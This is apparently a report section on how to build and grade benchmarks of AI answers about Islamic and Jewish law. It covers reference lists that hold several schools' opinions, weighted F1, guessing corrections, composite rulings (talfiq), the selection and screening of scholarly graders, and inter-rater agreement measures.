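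The instructions to GPT-4.1 include an example question about whether eating camel meat requires a new ablution (the washing before prayer). The sample answer says that it does, citing a hadith in Sahih Muslim. This is the Hanbali position, but the other three schools usually hold that camel meat, like other food, leaves the ablution intact. A model that learned to write questions from this example would learn to treat one school's ruling as the answer.

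The grading rules make the problem worse. One of their examples asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, and the reference is "Malia and Sasha". The rules grade both "Malia" and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as incorrect, which makes sense when the answer is a fixed list. But suppose a model says Hanbalis require ablution after eating camel meat and the other schools do not. The second half contradicts the reference, so a judge following the rules would probably mark the whole answer incorrect, although it is better than the reference. If the model asked which school the user follows, the judge would probably record "not attempted", because the rules give that grade to a reply that asks which Obama the question means.

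In a similar case outside law, a published question about the main objective of training oneself to love doing good in Islam has "true happiness" as its reference answer. The model AceGPT-v2-8B answered that the aim was to build a habit of good deeds, improve one's character, earn rewards and contribute to society. The judge marked this incorrect, and the researchers present it as a subtle error that the test detected. It is at least as likely that the question has several good answers and the reference contains only one.

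These faults affect how to read the scores. Fanar-2-27B, an Arabic-centered model, scored highest without outside help, with 48 percent correct. When the researchers let it search the Quran in several steps before answering, it reached 57 percent. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the same tools and some further training raised the score from 22 to 49 percent. A few disputed items can't explain gains this large. The absolute scores are harder to interpret because nobody has counted how many "incorrect" answers were correct in another school. Qwen3-14B did not attempt 82 percent of the English questions, and its score doesn't show whether it lacked the answers or avoided choosing between schools.

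### One correct option per school

Abdelaal and colleagues deliberately included disputed questions in IslamicMMLU. Its law questions come from al-Jaziri's encyclopedia of the four schools, from which a group of language models extracted 2,163 rulings on 797 topics. Of the 4,000 law questions, 3,200 test knowledge, and the other 800 are the disputed ones, each with a correct option for every school.

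The four options are limited as a set of reference answers because each school contributes exactly one, so they record disagreement between schools but not within them. Such a list would leave out Abu Yusuf's answer to the inheritance question. The researchers say that relying on one encyclopedia restricts their coverage of minority opinions.

The human check was also limited. The Al-Azhar professor reviewed 213 questions, approving 207, asking for minor revisions to three, and rejecting three. If the sample is representative, the 1.4 percent rejection rate implies about 56 bad questions among the 4,000, though with so few rejections the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 160. The researchers concede that, with only one reviewer, they can't tell whether a second professor would have rejected the same three.

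The statistics on favored schools have a more serious problem. A model with no preference should choose each of the four schools about 200 times in 800 questions. The researchers measure the departure from this with the chi-squared statistic. To calculate it, one squares the difference between each school's count and 200, divides by 200, and adds up the four results. They report that GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6 percent of the time, or 285 times. That count alone contributes 85²/200, or about 36. The other 515 answers contribute least if they are divided evenly among the other three schools, and even then they add about 12. So the statistic for GPT-5.1 must be at least about 48.

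But the paper also reports that, after correction for testing 26 models, only Claude Opus 4.5 still showed a significant preference, with a statistic of 16.06. A model with a statistic of 48 would pass any threshold that a model with 16 passes. With 800 answers, a statistic of 16.06 limits any school's share to about 31 percent, so Claude Opus 4.5's answers would be less lopsided than GPT-5.1's. The reported Hanafi shares of 32 to 33 percent for Arabic models raise the same problem, since they imply statistics of at least 21 to 27.

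The figures could be consistent if the shares and the tests used different numbers of answers. GPT-5.1 would fall below the threshold if fewer than about 250 of its answers counted, but the researchers don't report discarding most of them. Without the raw counts, readers can't tell whether the shares or the test results are wrong. The finding that more accurate models show less bias depends on the same data, so it is uncertain too.

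A neutral model may not choose each school a quarter of the time, because several schools can give the same answer. One sample question concerns a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. Under the Hanafi option, the marriage is valid and the guardian may only object. Under the Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali options, which differ slightly in wording, it is invalid or void. A model that picks "valid" and "invalid" equally often will choose the Hanafi option half the time. If 28 percent of the questions split the schools this way and the model chose evenly among the four schools on the rest, its Hanafi share would be 32 percent even though it favored no school.

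This might explain the Arabic models better than the researchers' suggestion that Hanafi law predominates in training data from the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali, and the Maliki school is strong in the Emirates and Kuwait. To test the alternative, one could group the options by ruling and check whether the Hanafi share remains high on questions where another school gives the same ruling as the Hanafis.

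### Scoring an answer against a list

*SAHM*, the test on Islamic finance, comes closest to accepting any valid opinion. It reports that the reference answers to 289 of its 2,000 fatwa questions (14.4 percent) flag a significant dispute between schools, such as one school permitting what another forbids. The rate is 22 percent for *zakat* (obligatory alms), where schools calculate the amount due differently, and 8 percent for *riba* (usury). In disputed cases, according to the paper, the reference presents the valid alternatives and the judge accepts any legitimate ruling.

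The printed instructions to the judge don't quite include this. Under them, the judge checks whether the model states "the same central hukm" (ruling) as the reference and whether it contradicts the reference. If the reference contains both opinions, a sensible judge may accept either. But the references come from official fatwa websites, and a mufti who answers by his own country's school often has no reason to mention the others. Such a fatwa would be counted as undisputed, and a model that gave another school's ruling would lose most of its marks. *SAHM* also removed scholars' names when cleaning the fatwas, which makes it harder to tell whose opinion an answer gives.

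The makers checked 500 errors by hand and concluded that they were real model failures, with wrong rulings making up 25.2 percent and fabricated evidence 12.1 percent. This is somewhat reassuring because fabricated evidence is an error in any school, but a "wrong ruling" is only as certain as the list of correct rulings it is checked against.

With a proper list, testers can score an answer in several ways. Membership is the simplest: the answer passes if the opinion it gives is on the list. This suits a question that asks for one ruling. For a question that asks what opinions the school contains, testers can borrow two measures from research on search engines. Precision is the share of the opinions in the answer that are on the list. Recall is the share of the opinions on the list that are in the answer. Testers often combine them into a single number called F1:

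F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Hanafi list for the grandfather and the brother has two entries. The relied-upon opinion gives the grandfather all 90,000, and the minority opinion gives each of them 45,000. A model that gives only the relied-upon opinion has a precision of 1 and a recall of one half, so its F1 is 0.67. A second model gives both opinions and adds a false one, that the brother takes everything. Its precision is two thirds and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.80. The second model scores higher even though its answer includes a made-up Hanafi opinion that would disinherit the grandfather.

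F1 also gives 0.67 to a model that mentions only the minority opinion. Someone who asked that model how to divide the estate would get the wrong division by Hanafi standards, yet the model would score the same as one that gave the right division.

Weighting the opinions by their standing corrects both results. Suppose the relied-upon opinion has a weight of 0.8, the minority opinion 0.2 and any false opinion 1. Weighted recall is then the total weight of the listed opinions that the answer includes. Weighted precision is that total divided by the total weight of all the opinions in the answer.

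| Opinions in the answer | Plain F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relied-upon and minority | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relied-upon only | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Relied-upon, minority and a false one | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Relied-upon and a false one | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Minority only | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are arbitrary, but the main correction does not depend on them. As long as a false opinion weighs 1 and the relied-upon opinion weighs more than one half, an answer that gives only the relied-upon opinion scores higher than one that gives both valid opinions and a false one. Testers could ask insider graders for the weights and then check that the ranking of models stays the same when the weights change slightly.

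With weights alone, a model loses no points for giving both opinions but swapping their standing. An answer that calls 45,000 the relied-upon share and 0 the minority one would still score 1.00. To prevent this, each entry on the list should pair an opinion with its standing, such as "grandfather takes all; relied-upon", and an answer should earn the full weight only if it gets both right. This is especially important for inheritance questions, because the family will presumably follow whichever opinion the model recommends.

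Whoever writes the list must also decide what counts as one opinion. In the guardian question, the four schools give two rulings for what may be four reasons. If the list has two entries, an answer that the Hanafis say "valid" and the others "invalid" has a recall of 1. If it has four, one for each school's wording, a judge might find only two of them in the same answer and report a recall of one half. Elmahjub and colleagues include tasks that ask for a synthesis across schools, and any test of this kind needs a rule for merging entries. It seems best to merge opinions that would lead a person to do the same thing, and to score the reasons separately.

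### Correcting for lucky guesses

A longer list of accepted answers also makes guessing easier. If a question has four options and one is right, a model that chooses at random gets 25 percent. If two are acceptable, it gets 50 percent. Testers can correct for this by asking how far a model has moved from the random score toward a perfect one:

corrected score = (actual score − random score) / (1 − random score)

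| Accepted options out of four | Random score | Corrected value of 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.00 | None |

When all four options are accepted, no model can fail and the formula divides by zero, so Abdelaal and colleagues are right to leave their 800 questions of this kind out of the accuracy score. For a test that mixes questions with one, two or three accepted options, the random score is the average across all the questions. If half the questions accept one option and half accept two, the random score is 37.5 percent, and a raw score of 80 percent becomes 0.68 after correction. Without the correction, accepting more minority opinions would raise every model's score.

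Written answers have no fixed set of options, so it is hard to know what score a model would get by guessing. Many rulings are either "permitted" or "forbidden", and if the reference list accepts both, any model that gives a ruling will pass. Testers can estimate the baseline by submitting the same uninformative reply to every question, such as "Most scholars permit this, though some disagree", and measuring how often the judge accepts it. If the judge accepts it 40 percent of the time, a model that scores 50 percent has done only slightly better than the uninformative reply.

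### Answers that fail only in combination

A person who follows two valid answers from different schools can end up doing something that neither school accepts. Suppose a man performs his ablution, cuts his finger so that the blood flows, and then touches his wife's hand. In Hanafi law only the bleeding breaks his ablution, and in Shafi'i law only the touch does. Both schools therefore require him to wash again before he prays, but if he follows the Shafi'i answer on bleeding and the Hanafi answer on touch, he will pray without washing.

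A man bleeds and touches his wife after performing ablution, then asks a chatbot whether he needs to wash again before praying. When he asks about the bleeding, it gives him the Shafi'i answer, that he need not. When he asks about the touch, it gives him the Hanafi answer, that he need not. Both answers are on the list of accepted opinions, but if he follows them, he prays without a valid ablution in either school, because the bleeding broke it under Hanafi rules and the touch broke it under Shafi'i rules.

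| Answer about the blood | Answer about the touch | Does he wash again? | Valid ablution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi: wash | Hanafi: no need | Yes | In both schools |
| Shafi'i: no need | Shafi'i: wash | Yes | In both schools |
| Hanafi: wash | Shafi'i: wash | Yes | In both schools |
| Shafi'i: no need | Hanafi: no need | No | In neither school |

A test that scored the two questions separately would give full marks in every row. A model that chose between the schools at random for each question would score 100 percent, even though one in four men in this position would pray without a valid ablution.

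Muslim jurists call this kind of combination *talfiq*. Many later jurists rejected it when it results in an act no school would accept, while others were more permissive. The Talmud similarly warns, at Eruvin 6b, that someone who adopts the lenient rulings of both Shammai and Hillel is wicked, and that someone who adopts the strict rulings of both is a fool walking in darkness. The discussion there limits the charge of foolishness to strict rulings that contradict each other. That charge doesn't apply to the man in the third row of the table, since he only has to wash once.

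To detect these failures, testers have to group questions that could concern the same act and score each group as a whole. One rule is to pass a group if at least one school would accept everything the person did. This passes the first three rows and fails the last. A stricter rule requires all the answers to come from one school, which would also fail the third row, even though the man's prayer there is valid. The stricter rule makes sense if the user has said which school he follows, but otherwise the first rule is probably closer to the jurists' concern.

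Grouping rulings takes extra work because someone has to know which ones interact. Ablution, prayer and marriage contracts are obvious candidates, since each has several conditions that must all be met. Rulings on fasting and on partnership contracts rarely interact, so a person could take them from different schools without producing an act that both schools reject.

The problem also affects how to read IslamicMMLU's bias measure, which treats an even split between the four schools as the absence of bias. Gemini 3 Flash came very close to an even split. But 34 percent of the questions in the law section concern prayer and 12 percent concern ritual purity, and a model that splits its answers evenly over such questions may be following a different school from one question to the next. A model that always answered as a Hanafi would get the worst possible bias score, but nobody who followed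 it would end up in the last row of the table. Test-makers would learn more by checking whether a model keeps to one school within a conversation than whether its answers split evenly across 800 questions.

### Ruling, reasoning and citation

So far, "opinion" has mostly meant a verdict. Experts also care about an answer's reasoning and sources, and a single ruling may have several valid reasons. In one exam for rabbis, a single mark has to cover the verdict, reasoning and sources.

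*LLM Semicha, Part I*, an undated article on a Substack blog, describes giving three models a question from the Israeli Chief Rabbinate's ordination exam and marking the replies out of ten with the help of the official answers. The topic was a forbidden thing that will later become permitted. A small amount of forbidden food normally loses its identity in a much larger amount of permitted food, but not if it will become permitted after a wait. The standard example is an egg laid on a festival, which nobody may eat until the next day. If it gets mixed up with a thousand ordinary eggs, nobody may eat any of those until then either.

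Medieval commentators explain the exception in different ways. Rashi says the egg will be permitted later anyway, so there is no need to rely on the majority today. The Ran, a fourteenth-century Spanish rabbi, argues from the likeness between the forbidden egg and the permitted ones. A set-valued reference for this question would therefore list one ruling and at least two reasons, each with its author's name.

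| Model | Mark | Main idea | Reasoning | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3/10 | Correct | Gave the Ran a reason that sounds like Rashi's | Cited a passage from the Rashba that the marker couldn't find |
| ChatGPT (o3-mini) | 0/10 | Wrong: made it a matter of which taste is stronger | Missed that the food will become permitted | Wrong chapter of the *Shulchan Arukh* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0/10 | Broadly right, though imprecise | Wrong: appealed to the food's importance | Wrong chapter, and a comment in the Tosafot that does not exist |

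ChatGPT and DeepSeek both got zero, but DeepSeek's answer was roughly right and badly supported, while ChatGPT's got the rule wrong. A developer who saw only the marks couldn't tell whether a model's problem was its sources or its grasp of the law. In training, a reward of zero for both would give DeepSeek no credit for the part of its answer that was nearly right.

A reference answer needs to name the authority who held each reason. Claude gave a valid reason but wrongly attributed it to the Ran, and a grader who checked only whether the reason was on the list would mark the answer correct. A student who repeated the attribution to an examiner would lose marks, but a cook who relied on it to decide about a festival egg would not be harmed.

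This is very little evidence about the models. It covers one part of one question, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the only marker was the article's writer, who mentions having spent time in an Israeli yeshiva. The comments are the useful part, because they record what someone who knows the exam looks for, which the totals don't show.

*SAHM* scores ruling and reasoning together, which could obscure the same differences. It says that it grades the ruling, so a model loses nothing for citing different but valid evidence. But to earn all four points for the ruling, an answer must also give the reference's key justification, and a bare ruling should earn at most about one point. Under these instructions, a model that reached the right ruling by the Ran's reasoning could lose points if the reference contained only Rashi's, contrary to the paper's stated intent.

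Separate marks avoid this. For the festival egg, the grader could first record whether the answer forbids all the eggs until the next day. She could then compare its reasoning with the list of accepted reasons and check that each is attributed to the right person. Finally, she could check that every cited source exists and supports the claim. An assistant or a program could do much of this last task, because it requires access to the texts more than a rabbi's expertise. The reasoning has to be graded by someone who can recognize a sound argument that is missing from the list.

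## Choosing and qualifying the expert graders

A grader needs more than legal theory to recognize a sound argument that the reference omits. Al-Nawawi, citing the eleventh-century jurist al-Juwayni, held that even a skilled theorist can't give fatwas without practical experience, because he may misunderstand the incident in front of him. *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law* (Omran, Hassan and Hassan, 2026) describes this view along with several rankings of jurists. In al-Subki's fourteenth-century ranking, a theorist analyzes the law, a mufti applies it to people's situations, and a judge has the mufti's expertise and also knows court procedure. A professor who has taught Hanafi inheritance law for thirty years but never answered a member of the public would be a theorist. He may be the best person to check a reference answer against *al-Sirajiyya*, but a poor choice to check advice to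 a family dividing an estate.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider grader needs training in the school but does not have to believe in its law. Raz's Catholic friend could grade halakha if he had learned it the way an Orthodox student does, though few people complete that training without sharing the faith.

Deciding who judges whether the training counts is harder, because a school of law has no official body that admits members. Testers who decide for themselves may choose scholars whose views they like. A reasonable alternative is to ask several institutions that the school's followers consult to suggest graders, and to invite the people whom at least two of them name. This still isn't neutral, because someone has to pick the institutions. In South Asia, for example, the Deobandi and Barelvi movements both follow Hanafi law but disagree about practices such as celebrating the Prophet's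 birthday. A tester who consulted only Deobandi seminaries would get a panel of genuine Hanafis who might fail an answer that many other Hanafis accept.

Some schools have almost no insiders left. The Zahiri school, for which Elmahjub and colleagues drew on two books by Ibn Hazm, largely died out as a teaching tradition in the Middle Ages, so only academic specialists can grade Zahiri answers.

Scores can mislead when the religious group is defined too broadly. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice on personal dilemmas fits the user's professed faith, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers first wrote 100 Protestant scenarios with a single guide to good advice. When models received the guide, their mean score ranged from 0.79 on Lutheran scenarios to 0.32 on Methodist ones. The researchers concluded that they were measuring which denomination the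 guide resembled, and dropped the set. A panel of "Protestant" graders drawn mostly from one denomination could cause the same problem.

They then had a language model answer 50 pastoral questions seven times, each time using only the authoritative texts of one Protestant tradition. The practical advice was the same on 78 percent of the questions and differed in substance on 16 percent, including questions about oaths and the use of force. Since models from one family both wrote and compared the answers, these figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a Lutheran could safely grade most advice to a Baptist, and that testers should identify the exceptions in advance.

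### What the credentials certify

| Credential | What it certifies | What a tester still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching license (*ijaza*) | A teacher's permission to transmit a text or teach a subject | Which text or subject? A license in hadith is not evidence of legal training |
| Specialist training in giving fatwas | Supervised practice in answering questions, usually after a general seminary course | In which school, and for which country's customs? |
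| Degree from al-Azhar, the Islamic university in Cairo | University study, which may or may not be in law | Which faculty, and which school of law? |
| Rabbinic ordination | A rabbi's or seminary's judgment that the holder may rule, often on dietary and other ritual law | Which subjects did the examination cover? |
| Israeli Chief Rabbinate examinations | Knowledge of set areas of halakha | Has the holder answered real questions, and in which branch? |
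| Qualification as a religious judge (*dayan*) | Advanced knowledge of court subjects such as civil law, marriage and divorce | Does the judge also deal with ritual questions? |
| Women's training as advisers on family purity law | Knowledge of the laws of menstruation and marital relations, with relevant medicine | When does she refer a question to a rabbi? |

The grader with the most senior credential isn't always the most useful. Omran and colleagues note that al-Nawawi and Ibn al-Salah accepted muftis who were competent in only one area of law, and testers can likewise choose graders for their competence in the area being tested. An ordained rabbi who answers kitchen questions every day is probably a better grader for the dairy spoon question than a judge who handles divorces.

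The credential should also match the task. Omran and colleagues present Wahba al-Zuhayli's modern six-level ranking of jurists, which places those who can weigh a school's conflicting views above those who can only apply its rulings. A jurist of the lower rank can check whether an answer matches a settled ruling. A grader who has to decide which of two Hanafi opinions deserves preference needs the higher rank, which few of the credentials in the table establish by themselves.

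### Choosing between kinds of expert

A believer who practices the law usually knows what her school relies on today, and users may trust her verdict more. But she may mark an answer down because it sounds impious or follows a rival seminary. An academic specialist has less at stake and may know several schools, but he may prefer the historically best-attested opinion to the one that muftis actually give. Either can grade answers about what a book contains, but if the answer advises a particular person, al-Juwayni's point is a reason to prefer a grader who gives such advice.

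Graders from one seminary will probably agree more often because they share reading conventions, such as where they expect an author to put his preferred view. But their agreement may reflect the seminary's habits more than the school's law, so the panel should come from several seminaries if the label names only the school. Graders from a single seminary are a sensible choice when the label names a ranking authority whom that seminary follows closely.

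Testers can also choose between people who issue rulings officially and people who teach. A teacher has marked hundreds of students' answers and has seen most of the ways to get a ruling wrong. An official mufti has public standing, but he may treat his office's position as the position of the whole school. *SAHM* relied on people who issue rulings, taking its fatwas from nine online archives. Official bodies in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Jordan run three of them, and the other six are run by or for individual Saudi scholars. Seven of the nine archives are therefore Saudi, which gives one country's scholars the most influence. When a model turned a fatwa into a multiple-choice question, evaluators checked that the question tested the same legal point and did not change the facts in a way that changed the ruling. This check requires less authority than issuing a fatwa, but it still requires some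 legal training.

A panel chosen by traditional credentials alone may contain no women, because many of the institutions that grant those credentials have trained only men. This matters most for family purity law. Women often prefer to discuss these questions with another woman, so a female adviser may know better than a rabbi which facts women tend to leave out. Some communities don't accept female advisers. A tester whose label names one of those communities can't present the advisers' marks as its verdict, but can still ask them to review the questions. Small branches raise a similar problem. A Yemenite Jew may be the only person on a panel who knows his community's practice, and a majority vote would overrule him on the questions the tester recruited him for.

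Graders' language skills also matter. The two experts who graded answers for Elmahjub and colleagues knew both Arabic and English. Atif and colleagues had native Arabic speakers validate the Arabic questions and answers that GPT-4o wrote, but a native speaker without legal training can approve a fluent sentence that misstates the law. Someone who reads only English can miss a distinction Hanafis make between two Arabic words, because translators often use "obligatory" for both.

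### When the same word means different things

In Hanafi law, a *fard* duty rests on definitive evidence and a *wajib* duty on strong but less certain evidence. The other schools generally treat the two words as synonyms, though some distinguish them in the rules of pilgrimage.

The difference affects what people have to do. Suppose a man praying alone forgets to recite the Fatiha, the first chapter of the Quran. Hanafis class the recitation as *wajib*, so he can make up for the lapse with extra prostrations at the end. Shafi'is class it as an essential part of the prayer, so a unit of prayer without it doesn't count. A grader who knew only the Shafi'i terms could get two Hanafi answers wrong in opposite directions:

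| Answer about Hanafi law | Correct mark | Likely mark from someone who knows only Shafi'i terms |
|---|---|---|
| "The Fatiha is *wajib*, and forgetting it does not void the prayer" | Pass | Fail, because the answer seems to contradict itself |
| "The Fatiha is *fard*" | Fail | Pass, because *fard* and *wajib* seem to mean the same |

She might be an excellent Shafi'i jurist, and a general test of Islamic knowledge would not reveal the problem. Atif and colleagues concede that their evaluation prompts did not account for such differences and that they gave up some nuance for a simpler scheme.

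A broad academic title can also leave unclear whether a grader knows the particular school. *IslamicTurathBench* describes its three professors as having doctoral expertise across the test's disciplines, including jurisprudence. But its law questions are based on six books, all by Shafi'i authors. A professor trained in Hanafi law would fit that description but would still need to learn the Shafi'i vocabulary before reviewing those questions.

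Jewish law has similar terms. "Glatt" originally described meat from an animal whose lungs had no adhesions. Many Ashkenazi authorities now also apply it to animals with small adhesions that come away easily, while Sephardim who follow Karo require a stricter standard. An Ashkenazi grader may see nothing wrong with an AI answer that any glatt meat is acceptable for a Sephardi.

### Testing the graders

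Because a credential doesn't guarantee that someone can grade, testers should have candidates do some grading before hiring them. A qualification procedure could have five steps:

1. The candidate describes her training and experience and declares any conflicts of interest.
2. She studies a written grading manual.
3. She marks answers to questions that the school has settled.
4. She marks answers with planted errors, mixed with answers that have none.
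5. She grades a practice set of real model answers and discusses her marks with the other candidates.

A grader may have a conflict of interest if they work for an AI company, helped write the test, or published a fatwa that is among the references. Graders' pay should not depend on how well a model scores. Kadous reviewed *FaithfulBench*'s Sunni scenarios, which came from an earlier test he co-wrote. The paper acknowledges that its expert review is an audit by the team, not an independent one.

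The manual should give the full label and explain how to mark minority opinions, missing facts and extra information. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading written legal answers, argues that a grading method should follow an explicit standard and give reasons for each mark, as well as match human graders' marks. It also concludes that a detailed, task-specific rubric does the most to improve agreement between automatic and human graders. Such a rubric probably helps human graders too. To record reasons, testers can copy *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of Indian law examinations that asked graders for a mark on each question, brief notes such as "case not found", and a short overall comment.

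A short test on the settled questions screens out guessers, but it doesn't reliably separate candidates who are right 90 percent of the time from those who are right 80 percent of the time. If candidates mark 20 answers as correct or incorrect and need 17 right to pass, a guesser has about a 0.1 percent chance of passing. The 80 percent candidate passes in 41 percent of attempts, and the 90 percent candidate fails in 13 percent. With 100 answers and a pass mark of 85, the weaker candidate's chance of passing falls to about 13 percent and the stronger one's rises to about 96 percent. If scholars don't have time to mark 100 answers, the tester could give a second set of 20 to anyone near the pass mark.

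Planted errors test whether a candidate notices mistakes in a fluent answer. Elmahjub and colleagues used false premises to test models, and their examples would also work for testing graders. One question describes al-Kasani's *Bada'i al-Sana'i*, a well-known Hanafi work, as Maliki. Another claims that Abu Hanifa required eight conditions for a *salam* contract, when the reference gives six. Testers should add subtler errors, such as calling a minority opinion the relied-upon one, and at least one that depends on the difference between *fard* and *wajib*. They should also include answers without errors, because a candidate who fails every answer will catch every mistake. A candidate who fails 18 of 20 faulty answers but also 9 of 20 sound ones is too severe to grade reliably.

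The qualifications of the person who sets the correct marks for these items may be in doubt. The tester can best address this by using only rulings on which several seminaries and the school's main books agree, and by dropping any item that experienced candidates dispute for good reasons.

Discussing the practice set helps find gaps in the manual, but it can also teach graders to agree with the most senior person. The practice marks should therefore not count in the results, and graders should work alone afterwards. The two experts in the study by Elmahjub and colleagues did not communicate and had only the written manual to guide them.

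### Graders who object to certifying a machine

Some qualified people will refuse the work on religious grounds. Elmahjub and colleagues report that Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Indonesian Muslim organization, prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas. In *Artificial Intelligence Use in the Issuance of Inheritance Fatwas*, Abdulrahman and Walusimbi (2024) explain that Muslim scholars regard giving fatwas without proper qualifications as a sin, and cite a report from the Prophet that the sin of an ignorant ruling rests on whoever gave it. A scholar may reasonably fear taking on some of that responsibility by marking a machine's answer correct.

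The fear that marking an answer correct amounts to issuing a fatwa has some basis in the law of fatwas. Abdulrahman and Walusimbi list acknowledgment as one way of issuing a fatwa, in which a mufti confirms a ruling in words or approves it by staying silent. If a chatbot tells a real user that he may pray without washing and a mufti marks the answer "correct", the mark looks very much like an acknowledgment.

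Testers can reduce the problem by changing what the mark means. They can word the form as "this answer matches the relied-upon Hanafi opinion in the following book" instead of "correct", and add that the mark is not a fatwa. A scholar who still objects might agree to report only errors. The contract should also forbid the developer from advertising the model as approved by its graders. Some scholars may see the work as a duty because, according to Elmahjub and colleagues, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy requires qualified scholars to vet AI output on religious matters.

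Anyone who still declines should be free to leave, but the tester should report how many did. Suppose she invites 20 Hanafi scholars and eight refuse. If the 12 who take part fail 10 percent of the answers, and the other eight would have failed 40 percent, the average for all 20 would be 22 percent. The published 10 percent would make the model look much better than the school's scholars as a whole would judge it.

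Blind grading needs care for the same reason. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* hid from its graders whether a person or a model had written each script, which prevents prejudice for or against the model. A tester in religious law can do this too, but she should first tell the graders that some answers come from machines, so that she doesn't trick the objectors into doing what they object to.

### Who graded the published tests

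The *AI Christian Benchmark*, from the American evangelical organization The Gospel Coalition, is unusually open about its graders. It names seven scholars and lists their degrees and posts, including professorships of theology and New Testament. They edited the rubrics and graded by hand seven AI systems' answers to common questions such as "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" A score of 65 or more broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, an ancient statement of faith shared by most churches. A score of 80 or more reflects the organization's own founding documents and other historic Protestant confessions. An answer that satisfied every Catholic theologian might therefore score 70. The graders' credentials support the claim that an answer is good by evangelical Protestant standards, which are narrower than the word "Christian" in the title suggests.

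The questions also did not specify a tradition, so a system lost marks for describing what several religions believe. The Gospel Coalition claims that every system could score 100 if a user told it which creed to follow. If so, the scores mostly measure which views a system presents by default rather than its knowledge of Christian doctrine.

Kadous and colleagues also name their reviewers, all of them co-authors. Daniel Slate, who reviewed the Jewish scenarios, spent many years in yeshivas. He read a sample of ten of the 48 scenarios, and his review led to corrections in the general guide and in the grading guidance for four scenarios. If all four were in his sample and the rest are similar, about 15 of the 38 he did not read need correcting too. The corrections changed the average scores by less than the normal variation between runs of the same model judge, so the averages are probably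 safe. But a developer who trained a model on the individual scenarios would have reason to worry. Benjamin Olsen, a Byzantine-rite Catholic, was responsible for the Eastern Christian scenarios and also for the Buddhist and Taoist ones. He has studied the sources of those traditions, which is not the same as training within them.

| Test | Whose expertise it relies on | What remains unsupported |
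|---|---|---|
| Elmahjub and colleagues | One associate professor of law for the references; two experts in Islamic law for a sample of grades | That insiders from each of the seven schools would accept the references |
| Atif and colleagues | A team that knew Hanafi law best, with advice from a domain expert on what to include | That the entries for the other three schools are equally reliable |
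| *IslamicTurathBench* | Three professors and a researcher with a master's degree | That its law answers match what Shafi'i muftis now tell people |
| *SAHM* | Official fatwa bodies and individual scholars, mostly Saudi | That scholars elsewhere would give the same rulings |
| Kadous and colleagues | Named co-authors, who each review ten scenarios per tradition | The scenarios that nobody sampled, and the reviewers' independence |
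| The Gospel Coalition | Seven named Christian scholars, with a Protestant standard for high marks | That Catholic or Orthodox theologians would agree with the scores |

Several of these projects used members of their own research teams as graders, and *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* relied on volunteers, whose workload it kept small. One reason is the amount of work involved. The two model judges in *FaithfulBench* made 204,195 judgments for about $4,000. A scholar who spent five minutes on each would need about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Testers can therefore get expert grades only for a sample. Relying on volunteers makes that sample cheaper, but it favors scholars with free time and an interest in AI, who may not be typical of their school.

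## Measuring how far the graders agree

Suppose two qualified scholars mark the same 100 AI answers about Hanafi law as correct or incorrect, and agree on 86. Whether this is good agreement depends on how many of the answers were correct. If nearly all were, two people who marked almost every answer correct without reading it would agree about as often.

### Correcting for chance

An agreement coefficient measures how far graders agree beyond chance. The usual one for two graders is Cohen's kappa:

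κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept her overall pass rate but assigned marks at random. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

The table shows two sets of 100 answers. In each set, the scholars disagree about 14 answers, and each scholar is stricter on seven of those.

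| | Half the answers correct | Most answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both scholars mark "correct" | 43 | 80 |
| Both mark "incorrect" | 43 | 6 |
| They disagree | 14 | 14 |
| Raw agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 77% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.38 |

When most answers are correct, each scholar passes 87 and fails 13. By chance, both would pass 75.7 percent of answers (0.87 × 0.87) and both would fail 1.7 percent (0.13 × 0.13), so they would agree on 77.4 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or 0.38. The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which answers are wrong. The scholars agree on only six of the 13 answers that each fails, so if one scholar fails an answer, the other probably passes it. A developer who wants the scholars to find bad answers would learn little from the raw agreement of 86 percent.

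Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha gives almost the same results as kappa for the two sets, 0.72 and 0.38, but it works with any number of graders, even if some skip answers. It also lets testers count some disagreements as more serious than others. On a scale from 1 to 3, for example, they can square the difference between two marks, so that a 1 against a 3 counts four times as much as a 2 against a 3, whereas ordinary kappa counts both equally. By the convention that Atif and colleagues cite, an alpha of 0.8 or more means the grading is highly reliable, and one between 0.667 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions.

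### Agreement that an answer matches the reference

Atif and colleagues' FiqhQA dataset has 120 questions on worship, marriage and divorce. Each question has an answer for each of the four Sunni schools in both Arabic and English, for 960 items in total. Six models answered all of them, and the researchers separately tested whether models would decline to answer when unsure. GPT-4o did best in English, with 46 percent of its answers fully correct. In Arabic it tied with Fanar, an Arabic-centered model, at 28 percent.

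To check the grading, the researchers took 96 outputs, 12 for each school in each language. Two people marked the Arabic outputs and two marked the English ones. The researchers do not describe these people's legal training.

| Alpha between | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| The people and GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| The people and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.73 | 0.46 |

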